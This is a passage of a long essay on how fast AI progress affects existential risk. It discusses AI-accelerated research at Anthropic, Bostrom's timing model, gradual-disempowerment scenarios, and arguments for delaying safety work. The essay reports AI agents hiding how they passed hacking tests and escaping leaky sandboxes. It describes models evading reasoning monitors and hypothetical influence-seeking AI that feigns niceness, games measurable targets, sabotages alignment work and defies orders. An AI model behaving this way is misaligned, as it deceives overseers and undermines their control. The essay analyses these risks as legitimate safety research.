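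METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that researchers' labour has sped up roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of its algorithms. Since training compute has not grown faster, the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding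 better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Safety researchers at the company can presumably use the same AI assistants. If Cotra's simple model applied to their work, ten times the labour with the same computing power would speed it up by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which would be enough to keep up. But if capability researchers took half of the safety teams' computing power, the speedup would drop to √(10 × ½), or about 2.2. These numbers are illustrative, but how a company divides its chips between safety and capability research seems to matter a great deal.

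Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it divides its efforts between capability and safety work. METR had planned to check the split, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. The public therefore has a rough estimate of the rate of capability progress and hardly any estimate of the rate of safety progress. AI may also help safety researchers less than it helps their colleagues, because current models are best at tasks with checkable answers, and a lot of safety research consists of deciding what to test and whether a reassuring result means anything.

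Some safety work has clearly sped up. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders it pays for reporting them. Anthropic was moderately confident of finishing by 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half. This is encouraging, but a jailbreak either works or doesn't, so finding them is the kind of problem on which AI is most useful.

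The company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has had a harder time. Its main aim used to be to fully understand how neural networks work. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that a run of incidents needed investigating, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers. Another was that an existing safeguard was getting worse. People can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of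 GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguards can lose their value as AI improves, which complicates the algebra above. Part of the work on new safeguards then goes into replacing old ones. But this decay depends on how capable AI is, not on how much time has passed, so a safeguard should last longer if progress is slower.

The team's change of plan is also a harm caused by speed. A research programme that needs ten years is a poor choice if the dangerous systems may arrive in two, and a much better one if they will arrive in thirty. But speed was probably not the only reason for the change. A complete account of how models work has been hard to get. Google DeepMind's team had also announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), when the acceleration METR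 measured at Anthropic had barely begun.

Anthropic seems to think that its safeguards need time to catch up. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects that progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI, from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

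A pause in release keeps new models away from the public, including criminals, but Anthropic's researchers can go on using them to build better ones. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed, but that the data on internal models rule this out. A long pause in release would make it harder for outsiders to notice the next warning sign.

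### Races and leads

When progress is fast, a company that pauses for safety loses more ground to its competitors. Suppose it delays a model for three months of safety tests while a rival keeps going. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the rival's models grows by 78% during the tests. With a doubling time of 12 months, it grows by 19%. A company that would accept the delay at the slower pace might well refuse it at the faster one, and if its rivals reason the same way, none of them does the tests.

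Competition also keeps information from people who could respond to it. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential material that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, including on safety grounds, because faster rivals would make the race worse. But the redactions mean that governments have to trust METR about a finding they might need to act on.

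The pace of doubling also affects how far one company or country can pull ahead. A six-month lead gives the leader's AI a time horizon 3.2 times as long as the follower's at the current pace, but only 1.4 times as long if doublings take a year. The real gap could grow further because the leader has better AI to do its research. Large gaps are dangerous because, as in the power-seeking argument, seizing control is realistic only for someone far ahead of everyone else. This applies equally to a misaligned AI and to the people who own an obedient one.

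A lead gives a company time to stop and test. A company that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be first, which a company that is a week ahead can't do. When AI advances more slowly, a company gives up less with each month of delay, though its lead stays the same length. Slower progress should therefore ease the race whether the lead is long or short.

### How slow progress can add danger

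Slower progress reduces the danger of a single actor dominating the rest but increases the number of people who could cause a disaster. When the frontier moves slowly, other companies can catch up, then governments with smaller budgets, and eventually criminals. If AI that can help people design pathogens stays near the frontier for ten years, many more people will have had access to it by the time better AI exists, including AI that is better at defence.

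People may also get complacent. After a few uneventful years, a government might close its AI testing office or a charity might move its money elsewhere, which would lower *r*s during the period when slower AI progress was supposed to help. There is little direct evidence on how likely this is, but even people who watch AI full-time can underestimate a change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A government used to a decade of slow progress would probably do worse.

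If advanced AI arrives late, people will also have had more time to invent a different kind of AI. Today's leading models learn from human writing and do part of their reasoning in words, which gives people some insight into what they are doing. A later design might do neither. It could be harder or easier to understand, and nobody can say much about which is more likely. This is mainly a reason not to assume that decades of research on today's models would apply to it.

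The last of these dangers comes from events unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic. These could strike in any year, so the total risk from them grows with the number of years people remain exposed. This is *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 4% over 40 years. The danger from first building transformative AI is mostly a *transition risk*, which people face once, whenever the transition happens. If advanced AI would help to prevent wars and pandemics, each year without it exposes people to risk that it could have reduced.

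### When waiting stops paying

Someone who could choose the date of the transition would have to weigh the two kinds of risk against each other. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a simple model of this choice, which Binder published in 2021. Another year's wait is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than the year's state risk:

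(yearly fall in transition risk) ÷ (current chance of a safe transition) > yearly state risk

Suppose the transition risk is 20% today and falls at a rate of 10% a year, which is about two percentage points in the first year and less each year after. The best length of time to wait then depends heavily on the state risk.

| State risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at that point |
|---|---|---|
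| 0.1% | about 30 years | about 1% |
| 1% | about 8 years | about 9% |
| 2.5% | almost none | about 20% |

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about existential risk for over twenty years, builds a more detailed model and mostly ends up near the bottom of this table. That is because he asks what would be best for people alive today, and they are dying anyway. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, a death rate of 2.5% a year. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) went well, he assumes it would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching at once beats never launching whenever the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies

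(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Few people would accept that gamble if they could make it safer by waiting, so Bostrom next assumes that the risk falls over time. When the initial risk is low, the best choice in his model is to launch as soon as possible, unless safety is improving exceptionally fast. When the risk is higher, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. An early launch makes sense when safety improves very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when the rate of improvement is somewhere in between. Giving less weight to distant years generally lengthens the delay, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

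The starting assumption matters more than any of these refinements. Someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival would not count ordinary deaths as state risk, because they don't threaten the species. If only existential dangers count, the yearly risk might be nearer 0.1% than 2.5%, and the best delay could be decades. Bostrom leaves that perspective for other work, but notes that his 2003 article found it could favor very long delays if they reduced existential risk. His case for short delays is therefore a weak reason for someone worried about extinction to hurry.

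Bostrom's account of when extra time does the most good is more useful here, and it does not depend on whose interests count. He divides the wait into two phases. In the first, AI capable enough to be worth launching doesn't exist yet, so safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and on theory, and they make moderate progress. In the second, the system exists but hasn't been widely deployed, so researchers can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He expects progress in this second phase to be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, close to the first phase's rate for several years, and very slow after that.

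With these rates, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or a few years once the system exists. If the decision-maker can also change the length of the first phase, shortening it is often best, because the productive part then starts sooner. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A late arrival date lengthens the phase in which each year adds only moderate safety, whereas a slow takeoff or a delay before deployment gives people time when it is most valuable. Two people who both expect slow progress could therefore reasonably disagree about how much safer it makes the world.

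The burst of safety progress is an assumption, though, and the evidence for it is mixed. Lindsey's team learns things from misbehaviour in real models that it could not have learned from theory. But those models write down less of their reasoning as they improve, so the finished system might be harder to study than its predecessors. The pause also has to be possible. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could pause alone for the most productive weeks, but a pause of several years would need an agreement among all developers. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

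State risk may also change during the pause. AI that is almost ready to launch could help people make biological weapons or swarms of armed drones, and the tension around it could start a war. These dangers would be reasons to keep the pause short. An effective treatment for ageing would lower the risk of waiting, so people could wait longer for safe AI. Bostrom thinks such a treatment is more plausible if AI takes several decades, so slower progress might also make people more willing to wait.

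In the most realistic version of the model, nobody knows the system's true risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. They still improve the outcome because the decision-maker can launch early after a run of passes or hold back after a run of failures, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. The benefit disappears if the decision-maker will launch regardless of the results.

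Bostrom treats the launch as a single event for simplicity, though he acknowledges that it may be a long series of small advances and deployments. He expects the same trade-offs to apply in that case. But holding back is much harder when the launch happens in thousands of small steps, each apparently harmless and taken by a different firm or government office.

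## How humans could lose control slowly

People could also lose control gradually, as companies, governments and households hand over their decisions to AI one at a time. This would not require a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and there would be no single launch to delay. The possibility matters most to someone who expects slow progress, because a slow takeoff makes a sudden seizure of power less likely but leaves plenty of time for this to happen.

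People already hand over decisions to autopilots and banking software, and doing so isn't a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Disempowered people might still be numerous and rich. The second condition means that an account of slow disempowerment has to explain why people couldn't reverse it, which is usually harder than explaining how it began.

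### Getting what people can measure

The best-known account is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described two kinds of failure, which he called going out with a whimper and going out with a bang. He thought these were more realistic than the popular picture of a malicious AI suddenly overpowering everyone, which he considered probably wrong.

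Humans could lose control slowly because some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes, but it has a much harder time telling how many crimes it prevented. Trial and error works well when a goal is easy to measure, because one can try thousands of strategies and keep whichever improves the number. Machine learning makes this search far more powerful, but it helps less with goals that are hard to measure, where somebody has to understand what they are doing and why the result would be good.

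At first, measures of success improve along with the things people care about, but later the measures improve while those things do not. An automated police department can reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. Companies can raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers persuade them that their money is having an effect when it isn't.

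People notice some of this and fix it for a while, by choosing better measures and banning the worst manipulation. But the system keeps getting more complicated, until nobody can work out what the next fix should be. People then use AI to search for one, and judge the results by something else that is easy to measure. They really are getting richer. Well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, since the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

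Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. He described the point of no return more clearly in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, where he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. Together these workers would be much more powerful than humanity, and people would have no other workforce to fall back on. AI systems would be doing nearly all the work in the world, and they would oppose a reversal.

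Humans could slowly lose control even if no AI system sought power. The systems would only have to be better at hitting targets than at serving the purposes behind them. METR's finding that AI does better on checkable tasks than on tasks that call for judgment fits this premise. But that gap might close, and AI with good judgment could help people choose better targets.

### Systems that seek influence

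The bang scenario requires AI systems that want influence for purposes of their own. Training selects, from a huge number of possible ways of behaving, those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. If developers reward systems for seeming nice and straightforward, then the best strategy for such a system is to seem that way.

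Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default. He saw some hope because training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right aims before they were sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Influence-seeking AI systems would mostly make themselves useful for a long time. A few would fail badly, as when an automated company takes money and disappears, but people would struggle to judge how large the overall danger was. If people were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into acting. To catch these systems, people would also need some advantage over them. Once AI was smarter than people, the detectors would have to be AI systems too, and those might also seek influence.

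The point of no return comes when people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Until then, a system that openly misbehaves risks losing its position, so it gains more by cooperating. Afterwards it may gain more by positioning itself for the world that follows a collapse. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. It could also come without any visible disaster. Military leaders might find that their automated forces ignore an order, and that the forces they send to deal with the problem ignore them too.

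Like a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control depends on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build. Christiano thought slower progress would help, but he was "scared even if we have several years". If takeoff were very fast, he expected essentially the same problems to arise inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

### Gaining control by getting richer

AI systems might also gain control without a crisis, by gradually accumulating resources. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) distinguishes this slow route from the rapid destruction of humanity. More intelligent systems would be better than people at acquiring money and power, so their share of both would grow until they controlled the future.

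Suppose AI systems own 1% of the world's wealth and earn 10% a year on it, while people own the other 99% and earn 3%. If both reinvest everything, the AI systems will own half of the world's wealth after about 70 years, without stealing anything. A 50% tax on their returns would extend that to about 240 years, even if the government wasted the money.

Grace describes the slow route mainly to look for holes in it, and the biggest hole is that AI systems don't own anything. Companies own them and keep what they earn, so a system that does brilliant work makes its owners rich. AI systems also can't vote, and people have good reason not to trust them. Grace adds that intelligence often counts for less than money, allies or social standing. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. (This comparison is rather weak, because no clever person can make a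 million copies of themselves.)

Grace also expects people with good AI tools to keep up fairly well with independent AI agents in some kinds of work. A smaller gap between the two would slow the loss of control, and governments could slow it further by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage. But these protections could change. She allows that AI systems might take power in the long run, and that persuasive ones might convince people to give it to them.

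Her last objection is that the whole argument also seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, can do far more than any individual, and seek power, but hardly anyone considers them an existential threat. She mentions one possible answer, which is that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. That would not hold for a corporation made up of AI systems.

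### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this worry to society as a whole. The economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because they need human workers, audiences and citizens. If AI can take over those roles, institutions can gradually serve human interests less while still working very well by their own standards. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument but usefully summarises how it applies to each part of society.

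In the economy, AI replaces human labour and then human decisions about what to produce and where to invest. A company that waits for a person to approve every decision loses business to one that doesn't. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and learns to exploit their weaknesses. In the past, ideas that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out, but that check weakens when nobody's labour is needed. In politics, AI drafts and administers the laws, and the state can function effectively without citizens taking part.

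Changes in each area encourage changes in the others. Companies that earn most of their money from AI lobby for laws that favor AI, and people surrounded by AI-made material come to see human decision-making as inefficient. Nobody decides on the overall result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, so it can lose control through many local delegations that were each reasonable.

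A hypothetical government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If half the workforce goes on strike for a month, the government loses about $2.9 billion, or 3% of its annual revenue, so ministers have a strong reason to negotiate. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue has doubled to $200 billion, but only $10 billion of it comes from workers. The same strike now costs the government about $0.4 billion, or 0.2% of its annual revenue.

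Voters may be happy at this stage, because the government can afford to pay everyone a decent income. Ministries replace most of their staff with AI that handles claims faster and makes fewer mistakes. The army and police do the same, partly because neighbouring countries already have. Elections continue, but if a government ignores the result, workers can't halt the economy, officials can't refuse to carry out its orders and soldiers can't refuse to fire on a crowd.

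People lose much of their bargaining power well before the change becomes irreversible. They can still vote to reverse it as long as they staff the army and know how to run the tax office. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how they could lose that ability. Institutions remove human judgment because they treat it as an expensive delay, people who no longer make decisions forget how to make them, and without that skill they can't effectively challenge the systems that decide for them. In the example, a reversal would also put 95% of the government's revenue at risk. The loss of skills alone probably wouldn't be permanent, since a rich country could retrain people, but the loss of control over the armed forces might be.

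Oil provides a partial test of the argument about revenue. Governments that rely on oil revenue have often been less accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. However, unlike the government in the example, Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

### Damage that builds up to a collapse

A slow process could also end violently without any AI system seeking power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt event ends or permanently cripples civilisation, from *accumulative* risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

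Her example is set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and small private laboratories use AI to develop more deadly pathogens. Governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people don't believe their governments, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

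Society might have survived the attack alone, but the attack becomes catastrophic because society has lost much of its capacity to correct itself. For example, if a serious shock arrives every four years and takes three years to repair, society recovers each time. But if distrust and weak institutions stretch the repairs to five years, each new shock arrives before people have finished dealing with the last one. Slower AI progress might help by spacing out the shocks.

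Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Survivors of a much worse collapse would still have farmland and books, so the scenario could kill an enormous number of people without being an existential catastrophe.

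### Is competition enough, or must AI be misaligned?

Christiano's bang and Grace's slow route require AI systems with aims of their own. Christiano's whimper and the argument by Kulveit and colleagues rely on competition, which puts any one company or country that keeps people in charge at a disadvantage, and they don't require any AI system to seek power. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires only careless or malicious people and fragile institutions.

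*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that competition could disempower most people but doubts that it could disempower everyone, because some people would still own the AI companies and command the army. If AI does what these people want, it can warn them that they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to make a deal with each other. The response estimates that the disempowerment of all humans, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

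In the comments, Kulveit replied that people with formal power do not always have real power. Britain's tax authority, which descends from customs bodies of about the 13th century, still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer has the real say in taxes or the use of the proceeds that he had then. A government's AI systems might similarly be loyal to the institution instead of to the people who nominally run it. Another commenter objected that the history of monarchy looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a gradual loss of power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to monarchs who resisted.

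The critical response also attempts the strongest version of the argument it attacks. Its scenario has about twenty leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully faithful to their users either. To stay competitive, people have to use systems that give them a little of what they want and spend more than 99% of the resources on something else. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and buy AI that flatters them rather than AI that tells them the truth. The response calls this scenario coherent, but calls cultural changes on that scale unlikely.

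The best objection is that such half-aligned AI may not last. People could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. If those systems were reasonably trustworthy, they would make the next ones more trustworthy. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the problem would again be ordinary power-seeking. But they might also improve only what people can measure, such as how trustworthy a system appears in tests, and then the slow loss of control could continue.

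If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, competition alone will probably leave a small group of people in control. Everyone else could still lose their influence for good, and a permanent oligarchy that squandered humanity's prospects would be an existential catastrophe too.

### Slow harm is visible harm

The main objection to all these accounts is that people would see the harm coming and correct it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would understand the problem much better once it had begun, could use powerful AI to help solve it, and would have enormous incentives to do so if everyone was losing control. People would have none of these advantages in a sudden takeover.

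Jedlička makes the related criticism that the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better, as if people would not resist their own decline. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811–1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects America, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform global decline less likely.

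This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The textile workers could see exactly what the machines were doing to them and still lost. British workers did win better conditions and the vote later in the century, but factories and armies needed them, an advantage that automation would remove. Jedlička concedes that societies' past success at correcting themselves may reflect survivorship bias, and that some harms become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels.

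People could notice a loss of control too late to correct it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for people to detect before they have ceded their authority. New technologies also tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If AI goes from making 1% of a government's decisions to making 99% over 30 years, following a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, the rise from 20% to 80% takes only about nine years. If people start to worry at 20% and can't turn back after 80%, they have about nine years to act, or three if the whole process takes ten years. If they don't worry until 50%, they have half as long.

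People may notice that they are losing control and still fail to agree to act. Those who are getting richer may sincerely deny that anything is wrong, and the AI systems they consult may give them the answers they want. Even if everyone agrees that there is a problem, each country may wait for the others to slow down first, just as countries have waited for each other to cut emissions and competing AI companies wait for each other to run safety tests.

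People also need to keep the means to correct AI systems. A government that can no longer collect taxes or command its army without AI can't easily use either to bring AI under control. The paper on military AI calls for research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and suggests that long-running studies might detect the loss before its worst effects. A cruder check would be to have people run a tax office or a military exercise without AI every year, and to stop automating further if they fail.

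## The case for leaving the problem until later

A person can believe that AI might one day disempower humanity and still think this is the wrong decade to work on it. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2060 or later can defend that position with four claims:

- Slow progress lowers the risk itself, because people see small failures before large ones and have time to fix them.
- People who take up the problem later will know more, since they will have the dangerous systems, or close relatives of them, to study.
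- Most of the work people do now will be obsolete by then, because AI designs will have changed.
- Pandemics, nuclear war, poverty and factory farming are problems today, and effort spent on them does good today.

The claims make a stronger case together than separately. Early work on a small risk could still be worthwhile if it was effective, and work that became obsolete wouldn't be much of a loss if the people doing it had nothing more useful to do. Together, the claims suggest working on problems like malaria or arms control for the next twenty years and reconsidering AI in 2046.

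In an interview, Ben Garfinkel, then an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argued that gradual progress should be safer because it reveals problems while they are still small and lets people start building institutions in advance (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He compared this with climate change, which governments have handled badly but would have handled much worse if the climate had changed completely overnight.

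However, the extra safety from slower progress depends partly on somebody using the extra time to prepare. One person can leave that to others, but if everyone who expects slow progress works on something else, much of that safety disappears.

### Mars and jet engines

The most famous argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's February 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overpopulation might then become a terrible problem, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

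Ng's argument was about tractability as well as dates. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so far off that he had no idea how to do anything useful about it. A year later, Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying he had no objection to committees studying the question, as long as he didn't have to sit on one.

Ng's evidence in 2015 was that translation software had been trained on far more English and Chinese than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. He may well have been right, but one of the most important new ideas, the transformer design behind today's language models, arrived just two years later. The need for a breakthrough doesn't mean that it is centuries away. Anyone who took Ng's dates seriously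 in 2015 would have missed most of the time available to prepare for the systems of 2026.

By late 2023 Ng was making a different argument. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he roughly estimated the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 100 years. He put the chance that a leading system adopts a goal that involves killing everyone at below 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems fail to stop it at below 1%, and the chance that it gains the means at below 1%. Multiplying these gives a chance below 1 in 10 million. If the risk is that small, the problem would barely be worth working on in any decade, so it hardly matters when advanced AI arrives.

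Ng called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that its assumptions were debatable. The second figure looks especially doubtful, because the systems meant to catch a rogue system might be copies of it and share its flaw. Ng also asked the Senate to fund government agencies to work out concrete scenarios for AI catastrophe and estimate their odds, which is itself an inexpensive kind of early work on AI risk.

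Yann LeCun is a purer example of someone who thinks the work should come later. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern neural networks. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain, but that this will take several conceptual breakthroughs. He thinks nobody can do the safety engineering until then. Fortune (2023) quotes him comparing the attempt to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets existed. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, and that nobody yet has a good superintelligent AI design to fine-tune.

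The year 1930 is a poor choice. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet that January, and one of his engines first powered an aircraft in 1941. Nobody could have tested a turbine blade in 1930, but engineers were already studying some of what would later make jets safe. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air, killing 56 people, because repeated pressurisation had cracked their metal cabins. Engineers had been studying this kind of cracking, called metal fatigue, since the 19th century, when it was breaking railway axles. More research on it in 1930 would have been useful for jets, though nobody could have said which part of the aircraft needed it.

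LeCun has also been working on safety before the design exists, though he presumably sees this as part of inventing the machine. He told TIME that he had worked for years on hard-wiring objectives into AI so that a system could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thinks designing those guardrails is somewhat similar to writing laws for people, and easier than others suppose.

The July break-in at Hugging Face did not change Yann LeCun's mind. He called such incidents "totally preventable" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said that OpenAI's agents did exactly what the company asked of them, and that their sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He has a point about the sandboxes, and he expects AI to become safe through fixes made after survivable accidents like this one. But OpenAI had asked its agents to pass hacking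 tests and had not asked them to hide how they passed. Preventable accidents will also still happen if companies don't prevent them, and OpenAI failed to build a good sandbox even though it had the money and every reason to do so.

### Important events can be hard to influence

Garfinkel made a subtler argument for caution in his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* The case for working on AI often starts from AI's importance: the long-run future matters most, technology will change it enormously, and AI will probably change it more than other technologies. Garfinkel largely accepts this but denies that it gives people a reason to work on AI. The industrial revolution was one of the most important events in history, yet it isn't clear what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make it go well in a way that would still matter today.

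A person can have a lasting influence on an event only if it could go either way, the result will last, and they know in advance which result is better. The Englishman would have struggled to meet any of these conditions by thinking about steam engines. He had better options, such as joining the campaign against the slave trade. William Wilberforce, who entered Parliament in 1780, led that campaign there, and it helped to end the British slave trade in 1807. He was working on a problem of his own time and could see which outcome was better.

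AI could differ from steam because steam engines could not take control of the future. If misaligned AI might permanently disempower humanity, the outcome could go either way, it would last, and most people would agree about which result was worse. But this argument depends on the danger being real, and the importance of AI is very little evidence that it is.

In 2018 Garfinkel thought the published arguments that AI was dangerous were thin. Most came from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and most predated the rise of deep learning, the approach behind today's AI. He still ranked AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas", because no other way of improving the long-run future offered much assurance either, and probably fewer than a hundred people were working on AI with its very long-term effects in mind.

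Both of his reasons look different now. There is more evidence that AI systems misbehave in the relevant ways, but the work is much less neglected. One more person added at least 1% to a field of a hundred, but adds about 0.03% to the few thousand people 80,000 Hours now counts. By 2020, Garfinkel supported the field's growth but disliked the message that people doing something else quite good should switch to AI. That seems sensible for someone who finds the arguments plausible but unfinished.

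### Russell's asteroid

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued against waiting in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The right time to start depends on how long a solution will take, which nobody knows in advance, as well as on when the problem arrives.

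That part of the comparison holds for AI, and it is the same as the argument from long lead times. People who say safety will be easy to add later are predicting how long it will take, with little evidence.

But asteroids are unusually well suited to early work. Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive, how big it is and where it will hit, and it will still be the same kind of object when it gets here. An early push also works much better than a late one. Ignoring the details of its orbit, an asteroid whose speed changes by one centimetre per second will be only 315 kilometres off course after one year, but about 6,300 kilometres off after twenty, which is roughly the radius of the Earth. There is no similar guarantee that an hour of research on AI risk does more good in 2026 than in 2046, and the people who want to wait think it does less.

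An asteroid with an uncertain path would be a fairer comparison. In February 2025, astronomers briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a chance of about 3% of hitting the Earth in 2032. They took more measurements before anyone thought of launching a spacecraft at it, and within days the chance had fallen to almost nothing. It was right to wait, and little was lost by waiting, because better information was only days away and decades of preparation had put the necessary telescopes and specialists in place. The danger from AI is different because another week of measurements can't settle it.

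AI also differs from an asteroid in a big way because people are building it. Russell made a better comparison in response to Ng, likening the situation to humanity preparing to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe, drink or eat there. Someone should obviously ask, even if the move is fifty years away. LeCun could reply that engineers would design the air supply along with the rest of the colony, and can't do much of this before they know what the colony looks like. The argument therefore depends on how much useful work people can do before they have a design.

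### Szilárd and Asilomar

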